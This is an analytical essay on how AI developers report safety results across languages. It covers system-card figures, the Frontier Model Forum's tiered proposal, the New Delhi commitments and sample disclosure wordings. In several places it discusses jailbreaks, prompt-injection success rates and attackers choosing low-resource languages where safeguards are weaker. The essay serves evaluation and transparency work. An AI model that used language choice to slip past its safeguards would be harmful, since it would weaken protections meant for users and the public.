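Someone who wants to know how safe a model is in their language usually has to rely on its *system card*, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. For its cards from earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested harmful requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian.

Ethnologue's totals for English, Mandarin, Standard Arabic and Korean add up to 3.1 billion speakers. With roughly 600 million for Hindi, 310 million for French and 250 million for Russian, the total for the seven languages is about 4.3 billion, or half the world's population. This overestimates the number of people, because someone who speaks both Hindi and English counts twice. Counting only first languages gives about 30%, so the share of people who speak at least one of the seven is between 30% and 50%.

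Speaker numbers alone can't explain the list. The list includes Korean but leaves out Spanish, which has almost seven times as many speakers and is one of the main languages on ChatGPT. It also leaves out Bengali, Swahili, Javanese and Zulu, in which GPT-4 had some of its highest failure rates in 2023. English is on the list, which would matter for a model like Grok that is weakest in English.

*Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests overall. The rate for the earlier Opus 4.6 was 99.2%. The newer model therefore failed nearly three times as often (about 2.2% versus 0.8%). The evaluation had the same scope as for Opus 4.6, so the 97.84% figure presumably pools the same seven languages.

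If each language supplied the same number of requests, the 2.2% is an equal-weight average. The failure rate could then be 2.2% in all seven languages, or 15% in one and zero in the others. The average also does not tightly limit the rate for everyone, since at least half the world's people speak none of the seven.

A figure like this supports the claim that, averaged over seven named languages, the model seldom gives an unsafe answer to a fixed set of harmful requests. This is useful evidence about casual misuse and weaker evidence about accidental harm, but it is not enough to call the model "safe across languages".

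### Averages for some risks, worst cases for others

In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that "output quality varies by language". The section on multilingual performance is in the capabilities chapter and covers two knowledge tests, GMMLU and MILU (the latter for Indian languages). The card also includes a multilingual version of the coding test SWE-bench, but there "multilingual" refers to programming languages. The headings on harmful requests, mental health and cyber safeguards don't mention language. Testers may still have used several languages for those evaluations, but failure rates by language are harder to find in the card than the knowledge test scores.

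The newest model, Fable 5.2, came out in November. Its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares it with other models on 14 benchmarks but gives no results by language for any of them.

Anthropic doesn't summarize every risk the same way, though. The table combines the Mythos Preview figure with figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 and from the Transparency Hub, a website where Anthropic (2026) summarizes its system cards.

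| Risk | Model | Published result | Kind of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests on many topics | Mythos Preview | 97.84% safe | Average |
| Requests that could reinforce an eating disorder | Opus 5.5 | 95.64% safe | Average |
| Harmful requests about elections | Haiku 5.5 | 300 of 300 safe | Average |
| Hidden instructions in emails and web pages | Haiku 5.5 | Attackers succeed within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time, or 24.4% when the model operates a computer through its screen | Any success in repeated attempts, with the weakest setting shown |
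| Jailbreaks of cyber safeguards | Opus 5.5 | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Maximum |

Anthropic's choice of figures seems to reflect a split between accidental harm and misuse, though it doesn't present this as a policy. It publishes an average for risks where many of the users are ordinary people, but where it expects determined attackers, it publishes what they achieved in 15 attempts or the worst thing anyone found. The summaries don't break down any of these results by language.

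Developers could easily report similar figures for languages. If testers replaced the 15 attempts with one attempt in each of 15 languages, the same calculation would give an any-language rate. A worst-language rate would work like showing the weakest setting next to the overall figure, and here the weakest setting was 3.4 times as bad.

The statement about critical jailbreaks depends on how the red-teamers searched for them. If they worked mostly in English, the statement is good evidence about English but poor evidence about Hausa. To make it a worst-case claim about languages, Anthropic would have to report which languages the red-teamers tried and how long they spent on each.

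The election result has a similar gap, because the summary doesn't specify the mix of languages the testers used. Zero failures in 300 requests rules out a failure rate above 1% for that mix, with 95% confidence. If the testers had divided the requests evenly among seven languages, each language would have had about 43, and the upper limit for the worst of the seven would be 6.7%.

A system card also has to make clear whether a result applies to the model alone or to the finished product. On Fable 5.2, a classifier sends many questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. If the classifier misses a dangerous request in Yoruba, the request goes to the strongest model. If it wrongly flags a harmless one, a less capable model answers it. If false alarms are more common in Hindi than in English, Hindi speakers get the weaker model more often for the same price.

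The Frontier Model Forum points out that nobody yet knows whether safety degrades outside English because of the models, the classifiers or both, and recommends testing the model and the product separately. Anthropic is well placed to do this because it already evaluates some configurations with additional safeguards and others without them. Reporting both sets of results by language would show whether a high failure rate in Hindi calls for more safety training or a better classifier.

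### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum's July 2026 brief comes closer than these cards to an explicit split standard for languages, but it covers only severe weapons and cyber risks. No developer can test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages in depth, so the Forum suggests dividing them into tiers. The tier names in the table are shorthand.

| Tier | Languages | What the Forum proposes |
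|---|---|---|
| Full | High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of risk actors, diversity of language families and scripts, and available resources | "Full capability" |
| Basic | Additional languages | "Basic capability" |
| Floor | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted investment in research |

For jailbreaks and other adversarial tests, "the threshold should be broader", because an attacker can pick a language that few people use. Developers can use speaker numbers to decide which languages to test most thoroughly, but a low number isn't a reason to leave a language out of adversarial testing.

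The criteria for the full tier conflict. The number of speakers matters most for accidental harm, and the presence of risk actors matters for misuse. Available resources matter mainly for convenience, and they favour languages with plenty of text, where safety training already tends to work best. Bengali, for example, qualifies for the full tier because it has 274 million speakers and for the floor tier because it is a low-resource language, so a developer could follow the brief and put it in either.

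Several other things are undefined:

- **The minimum.** The Forum gives no failure rate that would count as meeting the floor, and no test that would show it. A developer that invests in research on Igala but never tests the model in Igala has no evidence of a floor there.
- **The number of languages.** "Broader" could mean 30 languages instead of 20, or 500. For comparison, AILuminate, a public benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of harm in Chinese, French and English, with plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.
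- **Who decides.** The Forum calls government AI institutes natural partners for testing in local languages, but doesn't say whether they, the developers or the speakers should set the minimum.

These gaps are understandable because the brief describes "emerging practices" and isn't a standard, but they mean that two companies could both follow it and make very different claims. One might test 30 languages thoroughly and keep failure rates below 5% in 200 more, while the other might test five and accept failure rates of 40% in the rest.

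### No single score

The Forum wants results broken down by language, dialect or script, harm category, elicitation method (how testers tried to get the answer) and disagreement between graders. It also wants developers to validate automated graders separately in each language. The Japanese and Telugu results in the joint government exercise support separate validation.

Reporting this much detail requires a lot of data. Seven languages, five harm categories and two methods (plain requests and jailbreaks) make 70 combinations. With 100 prompts for each, a developer needs 7,000 prompts, and even a combination with no failures could have a true failure rate of up to 3%. If the true rate were 2% everywhere, about one of the 70 would still show 6% or more by chance. A table like this is better than one number, but its highest entry may overstate the true rate.

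Attackers can also mix languages, scripts and levels of fluency within one conversation, so a list of rates by language omits some possible attacks. The Forum recommends testing combinations of at least language, cultural context and fluency or expertise, and ten languages alone give 45 pairs.

This advice is in tension with the need for secrecy, because attackers could use a table of failure rates on weapons questions by language to choose which language to use. The Forum recommends keeping sensitive test items private while publishing methods and aggregate results, but doesn't say whether rates by language count as sensitive. Developers could publish the worst-language rate without naming the language, and give the full table to a government institute. This secrecy wouldn't protect much if attackers can find the weak language themselves with a translation tool, but the public would lose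 little from it. The case for secrecy is much weaker for questions about self-harm, because the people most at risk are users who would benefit from knowing which languages have high failure rates.

### Measuring uplift in another language

The Forum wants uplift measured for these risks, which requires a baseline for comparison. It proposes a separate baseline for each language, including what a web search in that language returns.

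The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of success using web searches in English, 0.5% using searches in the invented language C, and 4% with a model's help in C. Success is then eight times as likely with the model as with searches in C, but only twice as likely as with searches in English. The eightfold increase is the right figure for someone who reads only C, while the twofold increase is right for someone who reads English and writes in C only because the safeguards are weaker there. The baseline should therefore depend on the languages an attacker can read, which may include more than the language of the request.

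English tests can also understate how much technical knowledge a model can provide. Some of this knowledge is available mainly in other languages, and the Forum warns that a model may provide more of it when asked in those languages. Risk also varies by country, since an answer that is low-risk where biological materials are strictly controlled may substantially help an attacker where they are not.

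The Forum's recommendations would be expensive to follow. It says native speakers should carry out the adversarial tests, and each language needs people with both native fluency and expertise in the relevant weapons or cyber field. Export controls may limit who can see the questions, and every translator is another person who could leak them. For example, there may be no native speaker of Igala who is an expert on biological weapons and is cleared to see the test. So the broad coverage the Forum wants for adversarial tests seems incompatible with the quality it wants for each test.

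A two-stage test would ease the conflict. A developer could screen a hundred or more languages with machine-translated requests, then have experts test the ones where the model's safety looks weak. The Forum advises against relying solely on machine-translated English benchmarks, which leaves room for using them as a first step. The screening would miss some languages where safety is weak, because bad translations can make a model look safer than it is, so experts should also test a few languages that passed.

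### From policy proposals to the New Delhi commitments

In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange tested five advanced models in the 24 official languages of the European Union. They proposed that the EU require assessments of multilingual capabilities and vulnerabilities, and that governments support the development of multilingual AI.

If developers choose languages by official status, lawmakers in effect decide which ones are covered. In the EU, Maltese, with about half a million speakers, gets the same attention as German. But official status is a poor guide to both speaker-weighted and worst-case risk. The EU's official languages exclude Turkish and Arabic, which millions of people there speak, and attackers can use any language.

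The commitments developers made in 2026 were voluntary. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the companies that announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also describes them as voluntary agreements.

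One of the two commitments concerns data on how people use AI in the economy. The other is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". Tech Policy Press's *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* describes this commitment as the first of its kind and as a clear but nonbinding requirement that developers evaluate their models in multiple languages.

The Indian IT ministry's description, as reported in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, is weaker. Organisations and governments will collaborate on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages to make AI more effective for diverse populations. By that description, a company could keep its promise by helping to build a Tamil reading test, without publishing a failure rate in any language. Better benchmarks would still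 help, since the lack of usable data is one reason so few languages have safety tests. But the ministry's wording is mostly about AI's effectiveness and only indirectly about its possible harms.

### Two model wordings

The wordings below are for a hypothetical developer, and all the figures are invented. The first is for accidental harm.

> In November 2026 we tested our chatbot, with its standard instructions, on plainly worded questions about self-harm in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Weighted by each language's share of our users' conversations about self-harm, 0.8% of its answers were unsafe. The highest rate was 2.1%, in Hindi (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 2.8%). Our limit for every listed language is 3%. The chatbot refused at most 2% of harmless questions on the subject in each language. The seven languages account for 84% of our users' conversations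 about self-harm. We have no estimate for conversations in other languages, or for people who try to get round the safeguards.

The average indicates how many people get an unsafe answer, and the 3% limit gives speakers of each listed language a minimum standard they can hold the developer to. The interval for Hindi corresponds to about 2,000 questions, which should be new if Hindi was picked out as the worst language in earlier testing. The 84% also matters because if every answer in the remaining languages were unsafe, which is very unlikely, the overall rate would be 16.7% instead of 0.8%.

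A claim about misuse needs different evidence.

> We tested the released product, with its classifiers and account bans active, against attempts to get help with biological weapons. Red-teamers tried the same 300 requests in each of the 40 languages listed in the annex, both plainly and with jailbreaks. Experts counted an answer as a failure if it gave a novice substantially more help than web searches in the languages the novice reads. Five of the 300 requests succeeded in at least one language, and the worst single language had 2 successes. Our risk estimate assumes that attackers succeed with 3.5% of requests, and it is below our published threshold. We have not tested other languages or mixtures of languages. If anyone shows us a higher success rate in any language, we will withdraw this claim and restrict access until we fix the problem.

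This wording doesn't use an average across languages, because attackers can choose among the 40. The 3.5% is the upper 95% confidence limit for the any-language rate, given 5 successes in 300. It is five times the 0.7% measured in the worst language, but it still assumes only one attempt per language with each method. An attacker who keeps trying could succeed more often, so the developer would also need results on repeated attempts and on how quickly account bans stop such attackers.

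Testing for this claim would produce 24,000 answers, a lot for experts to review, although they could skip the plain refusals. It would still leave more than 7,000 languages untested. The promise to withdraw the claim helps only if someone reports the gap, and an attacker who finds it has good reason not to report it. For the untested languages, the developer would have to rely on a safeguard that works in any language, such as giving the dangerous capabilities only to vetted users.
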